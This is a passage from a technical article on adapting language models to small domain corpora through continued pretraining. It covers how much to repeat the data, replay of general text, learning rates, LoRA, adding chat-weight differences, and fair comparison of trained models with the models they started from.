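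Replay during the last stage is an alternative to early exposure, since it also mixes general text with the domain text. Baek and colleagues tested it on MusicPile, with general text making up 0%, 10% or 20% of the last stage. Models with early exposure did better at every rate. Replay at 10% helped the models without early exposure, but they remained well behind the models that had early exposure and no replay. The paper does not explain why replay in the last stage is no substitute for early exposure.

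Independent work supports the finding about repetition. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models at Apple on abundant general text mixed with scarce text, including German, mathematics and scientific papers. The best number of repetitions reached 15 to 20 in their main experiments. It was higher for larger training budgets and lower for larger models, but a wide range of values usually gave nearly the same loss.

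### The overfitting law, term by term

A formula in which test loss only falls can't help anyone decide how much repetition is too much. Baek and colleagues therefore model the training loss and the gap separately and add them together:

L_test(T, δ) = A × T^b(δ) + C(δ) + G(δ) × T^g(δ)

| Term | Meaning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A × T^b(δ) | The part of the training loss that further training removes | Shrinks as T grows, because b is negative |
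| C(δ) | The level that the training loss approaches | Depends only on the domain share |
| G(δ) × T^g(δ) | The gap between training and test loss | Grows as T grows, because g is positive |

Each exponent is a weighted average of one value for domain text and one for general text. For the gap,

g(δ) = δ × g_domain + (1 − δ) × g_general

The domain value is positive and the general value is negative, so a larger domain share makes the gap grow faster. For the training loss, both values are negative but the domain value is further from zero, so a larger domain share also speeds up learning. The remaining two functions, G(δ) = α₁ × δ^α₂ × e^(α₃δ) and C(δ) = κ₀ − κ₁ × log(δ + κ₂) − κ₃ × δ, are curves that fitted the results well.

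Some invented values show how the terms produce a turning point. For one fixed share, let A = 1, b = −0.3, C = 1, G = 0.01 and g = 0.6, with T in billions of tokens.

| Pretraining tokens | Training loss | Gap | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.50 | 0.04 | 1.54 |
| 80 billion | 1.27 | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| 200 billion | 1.20 | 0.24 | 1.44 |
| 400 billion | 1.17 | 0.36 | 1.53 |

Training loss falls throughout, but test loss is lowest near 80 billion tokens. The larger the domain corpus's share of the training data, the earlier this minimum would usually occur.

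### Choosing the share from pilot runs

To choose δ for a long run, a developer would use the law as follows:

1. Set aside some domain documents as a test set.
2. Pretrain with several values of δ, record the training and test loss on the domain as T grows, and fit the constants.
3. Take several checkpoints from each run, train each on the domain set alone until its test loss stops falling, and record the improvement. Baek and colleagues found that this improvement also follows a simple curve, a × T^b + c, with its own constants.
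4. For the planned T, subtract the predicted improvement from the predicted test loss, and choose the δ with the lowest result.

The law has 12 adjustable constants, so a close fit to existing runs isn't very impressive. Its forecasts are better evidence. From runs with shares of up to 5%, it predicted the whole test-loss curve for a 10% share, including the rise. From results up to 120 billion tokens, it predicted that a 2% share would overtake 5% at around 280 billion, which the paper describes as consistent with its full runs. (The paper gives 240 billion for the same crossover before the domain-only stage.)

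These pilots, however, used full-size models and runs of 120 or 200 billion tokens, so the paper doesn't show that a small model or a much shorter run would lead to the right choice. Sedova and colleagues tested their own formula across model sizes. When fitted on smaller models, it explained 65% of the variation in the largest model's loss on German and 73% on mathematics. That is useful, but the formula could still lead to a poor choice.

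### When a later start is better

Early exposure helps most when general text covers the domain poorly. Baek and colleagues tested this on English-to-Japanese translation with 160-million-parameter models and 1 billion tokens of translated text, varying the share of ordinary Japanese in the pretraining mix. As that share fell from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit of including translations early grew from about 2% to about 5%, then levelled off.

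It is harder to tell in advance how poorly general text covers a given domain. Five standard measures of similarity tracked the benefit closely in the translation experiment but gave conflicting rankings of MusicPile, ChemPile and ProofPile, one of them almost the reverse of the correct order. The best predictor was a general model's remaining loss after training on the domain set, which an organisation can measure with any released model. But with only three domains to rank, a correct order could easily be luck.

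Corpus size has a larger effect. Baek and colleagues repeated the MusicPile experiment with 30 million and 3 million tokens. After 40 billion tokens of pretraining, early exposure reduced the loss by at least 0.5% at every corpus size. From 120 billion tokens onwards, the benefit kept growing for the full corpus but shrank for the two smaller ones. In some cases, early exposure did harm.

Another experiment introduced the domain corpus late, taking a general model already trained on 180 billion tokens and training it for another 20 billion with a 1% domain share. With the corpus of 30 million tokens, this worked better than mixing it in from the beginning. With the corpus of 3 million tokens, it still caused severe overfitting, because 1% of 20 billion is 200 million tokens, which is about 7 epochs over the larger corpus but 67 over the smaller one.

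The paper attributes the failure of early exposure with small corpora to excessive repetition. That explanation fits the 3-million-token corpus, where even a 0.1% share means 67 epochs. It doesn't fully explain the result for the 30-million-token corpus, because a 0.1% share from the start gives about 7 epochs, the same as the late start, yet the late start did better. The model may have partly forgotten text that appeared only rarely over a long run.

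The best share also depends on the length of training. For runs under 30 billion tokens, a 10% share gave the lowest test loss on the full MusicPile set. Its test loss began to rise at 50 or 70 billion tokens (the paper gives both figures), which is 17 to 23 epochs. A 5% share was still among the best at 200 billion tokens, after 33 epochs. A smaller share therefore seems to allow more repetition before the model overfits. Sedova and colleagues, however, found that overfitting began at about the same number of repetitions whatever the share.

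A very small corpus can still benefit from being introduced early if the whole training run is short. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million from the target domain. They measured data efficiency, which is how many times as much target text a baseline would need to reach the same loss. The baseline used all the target text at the end of training, with no replay of pretraining data.

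| Target domain | Replay at the end | Replay, with the option of an early start |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 times | 1.53 times |
| Mathematics | 1.85 times | 2.49 times |
| Instruction following | 2.06 times | 4.80 times |

Their runs were 50 times shorter than those at DatologyAI, so a given share of target text meant far less repetition.

### Without the means to pretrain

Most owners of a small corpus start from a released model, so they can't introduce the corpus early in training. This may not matter much for a corpus of 30 million tokens or fewer, because introducing it late worked better in the long runs. DatologyAI has a commercial reason to favour early introduction. Its *Insights* page advertises a partnership with Thomson Reuters on domain models, and the web summary of the study ends with an invitation to book a sales call. Still, the paper reports the small-corpus results that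 count against its advice to start "as early in training as possible".

The repetition formula can also be used to plan continued pretraining, since rearranging it gives the total number of tokens to train on, T = E × |D| / δ. For the 17.5 million synthetic tokens made from the pump manual, five epochs at a domain share of 50% would require 175 million tokens, or about eight hours of training at the speed Yang and colleagues reported for an 8-billion-parameter model. Copying DatologyAI's late start, with a 1% share and about seven epochs, would require roughly 12 billion tokens and more than three weeks. A small organisation will probably have to accept a much higher domain share and fewer repetitions.

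Larger models usually need fewer passes over the corpus. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on 8.4 billion tokens of Portuguese legal text. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave correct answers in Brazilian bar exams the highest probability after about four epochs, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so after about one and a half. The corpus was large, but the study started from released models, as most organisations would.

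Adding related text can work better than repeating the same corpus more times. When Sedova and colleagues trained on the top 1% of documents by quality, which came to 26 million tokens, the loss after 30 billion training tokens was 2.80. Widening the selection to roughly the top 10% lowered the loss to 2.33. The water company could add the pump manufacturer's other manuals before training on its own documents for a tenth epoch.

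The choice of starting checkpoint may matter too. Developers usually lower the learning rate sharply at the end of pretraining, and adapting the finished model means raising it again. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, training on one continuous learning-rate schedule, with the target text in the final decay, was 2.8 to 9.9 times as data-efficient as separate fine-tuning. They suggest starting from a checkpoint saved before the decay, but few developers release one.

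An owner who wants the model to recall facts should test it on separate questions to decide when to stop training, as the KItCAT study did. Synthetic text should need fewer passes than raw text because it already restates each fact many times.

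## Keeping general abilities and instruction following

Continued pretraining on a narrow corpus usually makes a model worse at other things, a problem known as forgetting. Mixing in general text (replay) prevents most of the loss of general ability and has little downside. Replay probably does less to preserve a chat model's behaviour, because ordinary web text has few examples of an assistant following instructions. Training the base model on the domain corpus and then adding the weight difference between the developer's chat and base models can often produce an assistant with little extra compute.

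### Where the damage appears

A model uses the same parameters for every task, so updates that improve its predictions of pump manuals can worsen its French or arithmetic. When it trains only on manuals, the loss doesn't measure that damage. Training on each token also raises that token's probability at the expense of all the others, so a token that never occurs in the manuals only loses probability. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) locates forgetting in the output embeddings of these absent tokens, the vectors the model uses to compute their probabilities.

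The most direct measure of forgetting is the rise in loss on general text. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English dataset, then on 200 billion tokens of German. Its loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56.

Benchmark scores tend to fall for skills that the new text doesn't exercise. Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models on Wikipedia articles and then on research papers. One model's arithmetic got worse on Wikipedia and mostly recovered on the papers, while its general knowledge improved on Wikipedia and then declined on the papers. But the damage is often modest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025)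 found low to moderate forgetting in Qwen2.5 models specialised for code and mathematics, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports no notable loss of capability from training on documents about AI behaviour.

Continued pretraining can also make chat models worse at following instructions. In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) trained the chat version of Llama 3 8B on one billion tokens of recent news. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 63.8% to 65.5%, but the share of prompts on which it obeyed every instruction fell from 35.3% to 22.6%. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.1% to 68.0% when any answer format counted. It fell further, from 75.0% to 55.4%, when only the required format counted, because the model often solved a problem but didn't write the answer as asked.

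Continued pretraining may also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, although the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems nearly quadrupled the success rate of attacks on standard models. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that the examples with the largest gradients did the most damage and pulled models back towards their pretrained behaviour. Continued pretraining could plausibly have the same effect, since it trains a chat model on the objective used before it learned to refuse.

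### Smaller models and forgetting

Yıldız and colleagues trained each model on 159 domains, one after another, without replay. The ICML 2026 version of *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* concludes that smaller models learn the most and also forget the most. The table gives average perplexity (lower is better) from the 2024 version, for training that moved between similar domains.

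| Model | Parameters | Before training | Just after training on each domain | After all 159 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 27.90 | 19.46 | 27.52 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 21.54 | 16.58 | 20.11 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 18.89 | 14.33 | 18.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 17.36 | 12.28 | 15.29 |

The smallest model's perplexity improved by 8.4 points and then lost 8.1 of them, while the largest model's improved by 5.1 and lost 3.0. The finding that the smallest model learned more depends partly on measuring in points, because perplexity fell by about 30% in both. The finding that it forgot more depends on the order of the domains. When the researchers shuffled them, the smallest model lost only 1.4 points, less than the two middle-sized models.

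Other studies have also mostly found that larger models forget less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* found this for the Qwen models, and Ibrahim and colleagues found a slightly smaller rise in general loss at 10 billion parameters than at 405 million. *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, however, cites a 2023 study in which forgetting during repeated fine-tuning worsened as model size increased from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Larger models still need the remedies described below.

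### Replay

With replay, the training loss becomes a weighted average of the loss on domain text and the loss on general text:

L_mix = (1 − p) × L_domain + p × L_general

When a share p of the training tokens comes from general text, updates that would badly damage general prediction raise the loss on those tokens, so training tends to avoid them.

The repetition formula, T = E × |D| / δ, still gives the run's length, with the domain share δ equal to 1 − p. One epoch over 50 million domain tokens with a 10% general share takes 50 / 0.9, or about 55.6 million tokens, of which 5.6 million are general. A 25% general share would make the run 66.7 million tokens. Five epochs at 10% take 278 million.

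Ibrahim and colleagues instead kept the length of the run fixed and removed domain text to make room for general text. With a 10% share of general text, a run of 50 million tokens would then have only 45 million domain tokens. This allows a fair comparison of methods at equal compute, but the owner of a small corpus should add general text and keep every document. Their results for German were as follows.

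| General share | Loss on the Pile | Forgetting prevented | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.56 | – | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 53% | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 71% | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 79% | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 88% | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 95% | 1.22 |

The first few percent of replay prevent most of the forgetting. A milder change in training data, from the Pile to another mostly English collection, raised the loss on the Pile by only 0.27, and 5% replay reduced the increase to 0.06.

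Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, worked with corpora of 300,000 to 30 million tokens, much closer to the sizes that most organisations have. They trained models of 41 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 12 domains, with general shares of up to 5%, and concluded that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting. They fitted this formula:

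General loss after training = general loss before + A × D^β / [(1 + B × p) × N]^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of unique domain tokens, and the other letters except p are constants fitted for each domain. Forgetting grows with corpus size because a model can train longer on a larger corpus before it overfits, and so moves further from its starting point.

The middle term gives the effect of replay. For research papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so a 1% share of replay data divides the term by (1 + 5.44)^0.74, or about 4. The same share divides it by about 28 for machine-generated mathematics problems, which differ greatly from web text, and by only 2 for Wikipedia. The last term, E, is about 0.05 in every domain and doesn't depend on replay. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to a learning rate higher than the one at the end of pretraining. By their formula, 1% replay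 removes much of the forgetting but not all of it.

In Bethune and colleagues' experiments, replay barely raised domain loss, and on 900,000 tokens of company emails it slightly lowered the loss by reducing overfitting. One run with 1% replay needed only about 600,000 general tokens. A much smaller pool of general text worked less well in long runs, because the model saw the same text so many times that it overfitted to that too.

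*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports a larger loss of domain improvement from replay than earlier work. In three model designs, 25% replay reduced forgetting by about 70% but also reduced the improvement on the domain by about 6%. A replay share of 5% to 10% seems a reasonable first choice for English text, with more for a new language. Few developers release their pretraining data, so the general text will usually have to come from an open web collection. For a chat model, it probably makes sense to include some chats as well.

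### The learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each update, and by the end of pretraining it is often a tenth of its peak or less. Continued training can use this low final rate, which changes the model least but may slow learning, or raise the rate again (re-warming) and then lower it (re-decaying).

Ibrahim and colleagues compared these options on runs of 200 and 300 billion tokens. Re-warming and re-decaying the learning rate gave clearly better results on the new data than holding it constant at a high or low value. Raising the peak rate increased both learning and forgetting. The length of the warm-up made no lasting difference. With 5% replay for English or 25% for German, the models matched or came close to the average loss of models trained from scratch on both datasets together.

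This recipe doesn't transfer directly to a small corpus. In an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Gupta, Thérien and colleagues, 2023), re-warming first raised the loss on both old and new data and helped only later. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm-up took about 3 billion tokens in the English runs, more than 50 times the whole 55.6-million-token run above. At their batch size of about 2.3 million tokens, the smaller run would last only 25 updates.

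Bethune and colleagues used smaller batches and a constant learning rate of one-thirtieth of the pretraining peak, which is a better starting point for a small corpus. They avoided a decay schedule because it requires knowing in advance when training will stop. Once a pilot run has shown roughly when to stop, a short warm-up and a decay to near zero are worth trying, with two or three different peak learning rates. If the new text has little effect even on the domain loss, the peak is probably too low.

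### Training small added matrices

LoRA multiplies its two small added matrices, A and B, to form a correction to a frozen weight matrix W:

W_new = W + γ × A × B

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, A can be 4,096 × r and B can be r × 4,096, where r is the rank. The scaling factor is γ. With r = 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. This restriction saves memory and limits how much training can change the model.

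*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full training on Llama-2-7B. The table shows its results for continued pretraining with the highest LoRA rank, 256, after 16 or 20 billion tokens. The general score is the average of three tests of common sense and school science.

| Training | Domain test | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Code, full training | 26.3% | 54.5% |
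| Code, LoRA | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics, full training | 29.3% | 61.3% |
| Mathematics, LoRA | 20.3% | 61.6% |

When trained on code, LoRA scored 4 points lower than full finetuning on programming but 7 points higher on general ability. On mathematics, it scored 9 points lower and had almost no advantage in general ability, perhaps because the mathematics corpus was largely English sentences and caused little forgetting anyway. The LoRA runs also suggest that output embeddings explain only part of the forgetting, because those embeddings were frozen and the models still lost some general ability when trained on code.

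Biderman and colleagues advise against LoRA for continued pretraining, but that may be too strict for small corpora. Their shortest run used 250 million tokens, and results for different LoRA ranks diverged clearly only after about 1 billion tokens of code or 4 billion of mathematics. LoRA might have enough capacity for a run of 55.6 million tokens, though their experiments can't confirm this. Developers also use LoRA on larger corpora. *Soro* (2026) describes a Tajik model trained with LoRA on 1.9 billion tokens, at ranks of 64 and 128.

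LoRA's results depend heavily on its settings. In Biderman and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, applying LoRA only to the attention layers did worse than including the feed-forward layers, which produced most of the gain. They recommend a rank of 256 on all layers if memory allows, and a learning rate about ten times that of full training. LoRA also tended to train more slowly than full training at the same batch size, so it mainly saves memory.

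### Stopping early

In Bethune and colleagues' typical run, general loss rose throughout, so training past the lowest point of the held-out domain loss made the model worse on both measures. Stopping at that point requires no extra work beyond the evaluation, and saving several checkpoints lets the owner go back to an earlier one.

Task scores can be misleading early in a run. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) tracked models during medical training and found that their scores on medical tasks first dropped and then rose, although perplexity on medical text improved steadily. Stopping at the first drop would have been too soon. An owner who chooses a checkpoint by its recall of the documents should also check that its scores on general tests haven't fallen too far.

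### Three ways to obtain an assistant

A continued-pretrained base model still needs to become an assistant. The owner can instruction-tune it, which means supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of requests and good responses. Alternatively, the owner can start from the developer's chat model and train that on the documents. The third option is to train the base model and add the weight difference between the developer's chat and base models, a method introduced in *Chat Vector* (2023):

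θ_new = θ_trained + (θ_chat − θ_base)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the chat model and 0.48 after domain training, chat training added 0.03, so the new value is 0.48 + 0.03 = 0.51. The method assumes that the changes from chat training and domain training can be added together.

Jindal and colleagues tested the second and third options on Llama 3 8B with the same news articles.

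| Model | All instructions followed | MMLU | Mathematics, any format | Mathematics, required format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 35.3% | 63.8% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| Chat model trained on 100 million tokens | 29.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% | 65.4% |
| Chat model trained on 1 billion tokens | 22.6% | 65.5% | 68.0% | 55.4% |
| Base model trained on 100 million tokens, plus the weight difference | 37.5% | 67.7% | 74.8% | 46.9% |
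| Base model trained on 1 billion tokens, plus the weight difference | 37.5% | 67.5% | 73.2% | 49.5% |

Adding the weight difference restored most of what direct training had damaged, and needed no instruction data. The exception was following the required answer format in mathematics, where it did worse than training the chat model directly. Training on the news had already lowered the base model's score on this measure from 49.2% to 34.0% after 100 million tokens, so adding the weight difference apparently didn't repair that damage. More seriously, none of the tests covered the news, so although chat behaviour came back, the experiment doesn't show whether the new knowledge survived the addition.

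The method also works less reliably on some models. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score 3.18% above that of the model that supplied the weight difference. It did not improve a 30-billion-parameter model that activates about 3 billion parameters at a time, whose losses were mostly in English. Jindal and colleagues saw little benefit at 1.5 billion parameters when they moved weight differences between two Qwen versions. The method works only if the developer has released both a base and a chat model.

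The simplest option is to train the chat model directly, as the KItCAT experiments did on very small corpora. The loss of instruction following after 100 million tokens is a reason to use a low learning rate, few epochs and perhaps LoRA. Some developers repair the damage afterwards by merging, which combines the weights of two models. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes merging medically trained chat models with the original ones to do this. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that this use of merging is common but has received less systematic study.

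Instruction tuning gives the owner the most control, but it needs good data. New knowledge can survive it, since Yang and colleagues' EntiGraph model summarised the articles from memory after instruction tuning. Jindal and colleagues recommend training the base model and then instruction-tuning it, but the section they cite in support tests weight differences on another model. Soro's developers tuned on 40,000 examples and then also tried merging in Gemma 3's chat model. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026), tuning a clinical model on about 410,000 examples took over 18 hours on one B200 processor, whereas merging it with a chat model required no training.

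For a small corpus, adding the weight difference is the best method to try first when both models are available, because it takes little compute and is easy to undo. If the answers are then in the wrong format, a short round of instruction tuning may fix it. Jindal and colleagues did not test refusals, so the owner should check those separately before releasing the assistant.

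## Testing whether the model has gained anything

To find out whether training has worked, an owner should give the same unseen questions to the trained model and the exact model it started from, with a prompt suited to each. Many reported gains shrink or disappear under these conditions. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tested seven medical language models this way and found that they clearly beat the general models they were trained from in only about one comparison in eight. Some later studies found larger gains, but switching to a newer general model can bring as much improvement without further training.

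### The procedure in order

For the pump manual, a fair test would go as follows:

1. Write the questions before generating any training text, and divide them into two sets. Use the development set to choose prompts and decide when to stop training, and keep the test set for the final comparison. The manual must contain the facts that the questions ask about, but the model must not have trained on the questions themselves.
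2. Search the training text, including any synthetic text, for the test questions and close rewordings of them, and delete what turns up.
3. Choose the prompt for each model separately, using the development questions.
4. Test the exact model that training started from. If the trained model also received instruction tuning, give the starting model the same tuning.
5. Test the starting model with the right page in its prompt, and again with a search tool that has to find the page. The first result is needed to calculate the share of the gap closed, and the second shows whether training did better than retrieval.
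6. Run general benchmarks and a test of instruction following on both models, to see what training has damaged.
7. Compare the two models' answers question by question, and work out how much of the difference could be due to chance.

### Overlap between the test and the training text

A model's test score is unreliable if the model has trained on the test's questions or near copies of them, a problem known as contamination. Clinical-Camel, a medical model, had trained on 4,000 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so Jeong and colleagues left MedQA out of the model's results.

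A search for long runs of shared words finds copied questions but misses rewordings and translations. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) used German translations of English tests, which rules out exact matches with the originals. But they note that contamination can carry over between languages, and that they couldn't check for it because Qwen's developers haven't published the training data for the models they used.

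If the starting model was already trained on the test questions, contamination may make both models' scores too high, leaving less room for a gain. If the questions appear only in the domain corpus, only the trained model's score is inflated, and the gain looks too large. The starting model is unlikely to have been trained on questions drawn from an organisation's private documents, but the organisation's synthetic text could still contain them.

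### A separate prompt for each model

The wording and layout of a prompt can change a model's score, and the best prompt for one model is rarely the best for another. Jeong and colleagues tried every combination of 11 layouts and 10 sets of example questions, then used up to 500 separate questions to choose the best combination for each model.

The choice of prompts can reverse the result, even when the differences between layouts look trivial. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, reports such a reversal for Clinical-Camel and its starting model, Llama-2-70B. When each model used its own best prompts, Clinical-Camel won none of its comparisons on medical knowledge and lost 36.4%. When both models used Clinical-Camel's best prompts, it won 54.5% and lost none. On one test,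 the best layout for Clinical-Camel put asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while the best one for Llama-2-70B used hash signs and a colon.

Grading and the order of answer options can also distort a comparison. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 30 medical benchmarks on 61 models and noticed that medically fine-tuned models were more likely to give correct answers in an unexpected format. Their grading program therefore accepts the letter of the right option, its text, or both. They also shuffled the answer options. On one small test, the scores of xAI's Grok 4 varied by 11 points when the order changed, but by only 2 points across repeated runs with the same order.

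### Sampling error

A test is a sample of all the questions someone might ask, so its score is uncertain. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 4.5 points with the 468 questions in the news-article experiment and 1.4 points with the 4,609 questions that Yang and colleagues used. For an owner who writes only 50 questions, it is nearly 14 points.

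These margins apply to a single score. If two models answered different sets of 468 questions, the margin on the difference between them would be about 6.4 points. It is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. Let b be the number of questions that only the trained model answers correctly, and c the number that only the starting model does. Then

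gain = (b − c) / n

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose training corrects 40 of 468 answers and spoils 20 others. The gain is 4.3 percentage points with a margin of error of 3.2, so it is probably real. If training corrects 100 answers and spoils 80, the gain is still 4.3 points, but the margin is 5.6, so it could be due to chance. Comparing individual answers also shows which facts the model never learned, which Xue and colleagues found a rising average can hide.

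Jeong and colleagues used the bootstrap, which serves the same purpose without a formula. They drew 10,000 random samples from the test questions, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference in accuracy each time. They counted a medical model as better only if the middle 95% of those differences lay above zero. Neither method covers every source of error. Questions about the same document tend to be easy or hard together, which makes the true margin wider, and a second training run might produce a different model.

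### An 8.1% gain that stayed below guessing

*Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (Faroz, 2025) reports an 8.1% gain on MMLU after continued pretraining of a 125-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of educational web pages. This is a relative gain; the score rose 1.86 percentage points, from 23.04% to 24.90%.

MMLU questions have four options, so both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. If Faroz used the full test set of about 14,000 questions, the margin of error on each score would be about 0.7 points, and sampling error alone probably wouldn't explain the rise or why the first score was so far below 25%. The model may have favoured one answer letter, which would give a low score if that letter was right less often than the others. Training could have weakened this bias without teaching the model any of the tested subjects.

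Faroz's HellaSwag result is more convincing. On this test, a model picks the most likely ending to a short passage, and accuracy rose from 38.16% to 41.05%, well above guessing. Scores fell by a relative 5.2% on a reading-comprehension test and 3.0% on a pronoun test. The model may have become better at continuing text, but its MMLU score is not evidence of academic knowledge.

### Why a lower loss need not raise the score

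Faroz's training loss fell from about 2.35 to 2.03 over the same run, which Faroz takes as a sign of more effective knowledge acquisition. But much of that fall may come from layout and stock phrases, and the facts needed to answer test questions barely affect the average loss.

A model could learn every important fact in a set of documents with little effect on its average loss. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 tokens in the set give the answers to an engineer's questions. If training raises the probability of each from 0.01 to 0.5, the average loss falls by only 0.02. Slightly better predictions of the other 9,950 tokens could lower the loss by ten times as much.

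Multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't reflect many real changes in probability. If the right option rises from 0.10 to 0.30 while a wrong one stays at 0.40, the model has improved but still gives the wrong answer.

Ratings of written answers can mislead in the opposite direction. Doll and colleagues trained eight Qwen chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. They merged each checkpoint with its starting model to preserve instruction following. They then used GPT-5-mini to compare the merged model's written answers with the starting model's, and multiple-choice questions to measure the merged model's medical knowledge.

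| Measure | Typical training needed for 90% of the total gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini's preference for the answers | 1.7 billion tokens |
| Change in the words the model uses | 1.9 billion tokens |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 3.5 billion tokens |

Scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factuality kept improving until the end of training. So the models sounded like medical experts before they had learned most of the medicine they eventually learned. But this difference in timing is uncertain, because Doll and colleagues could estimate both rates for only six models. Five of the six followed this order, and the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

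A small corpus increases the risk of mistaking a change in style for a gain in knowledge, because training on tens of millions of tokens may change little besides the model's style. An engineer who likes the trained model's answers about pumps should still check that the service intervals are correct.

### Medical models against their starting models

Jeong and colleagues compared seven medical models with their starting models on up to 13 sets of multiple-choice questions each. With three example questions in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. The seven models came out in 2023 and 2024, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

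The extended version adds three models, questions about hospital patients' notes, and fine-tuning on each test's own training questions. It pools all the comparisons instead of averaging the models' rates, so its figures for the same test differ slightly from those in the original version.

| Test | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples in the prompt | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
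| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The 12.4% in the second row is 11 wins in 89 comparisons. BioMistral-7B had six of the wins and OpenBioLLM-70B had four. Even if no medical model had differed from its starting model, chance would probably have produced about two wins. BioMistral, trained on biomedical papers, was the only model that won more often than it lost both with examples and without them.

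The losses are weaker evidence than the lack of wins. When the researchers took each model's most probable answer letter instead of letting it write freely, losses on medical knowledge with three examples fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while wins stayed at about 11%. Many of the losing models had probably kept their medical knowledge but got worse at answering in the required format.

Jeong and colleagues measured how much looser testing could exaggerate the gains. Their study covered nine families of medical models, including two that also process images. The developers of six had compared them with their starting models, but none had tested for statistical significance. To imitate the looser practice, Jeong and colleagues chose prompts to suit only the medical model and counted any higher score as a win. On tests of medical knowledge with no examples in the prompt, the win rate rose from 9.0%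 to 74.2%.

Some builders, including Meditron's, also claim that continued pretraining gives a model a better start for fine-tuning. The last two rows of the table partly support this claim. After fine-tuning, the medical models never lost on medical knowledge, but their average advantage was only 1.6 points, and on clinical notes nearly every comparison was a tie.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models already knew much of the material. Most of the medical models had trained on papers from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, and many general training sets also include PubMed text. This explanation doesn't apply to a private maintenance manual, so the study isn't a reason to expect continued pretraining on one to fail.

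### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Gains are clearer when the starting model has seen less of the domain. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, by the team behind Doll and colleagues' study, covers German medicine. The team trained three chat models for two epochs on 5.1 billion words and tested them on medical exam questions in German.

| Model | Before training | After training | After merging with the starting model |
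|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

Each average has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the two smaller models' gains of about 6 points are probably real, but the largest model's 1.6-point gain could be due to chance. Malaquias Junior and colleagues found that their specialised Portuguese models did better than the general versions in law, medicine and accounting at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the probability the models assigned to correct exam answers, which can rise without the models getting more questions right.

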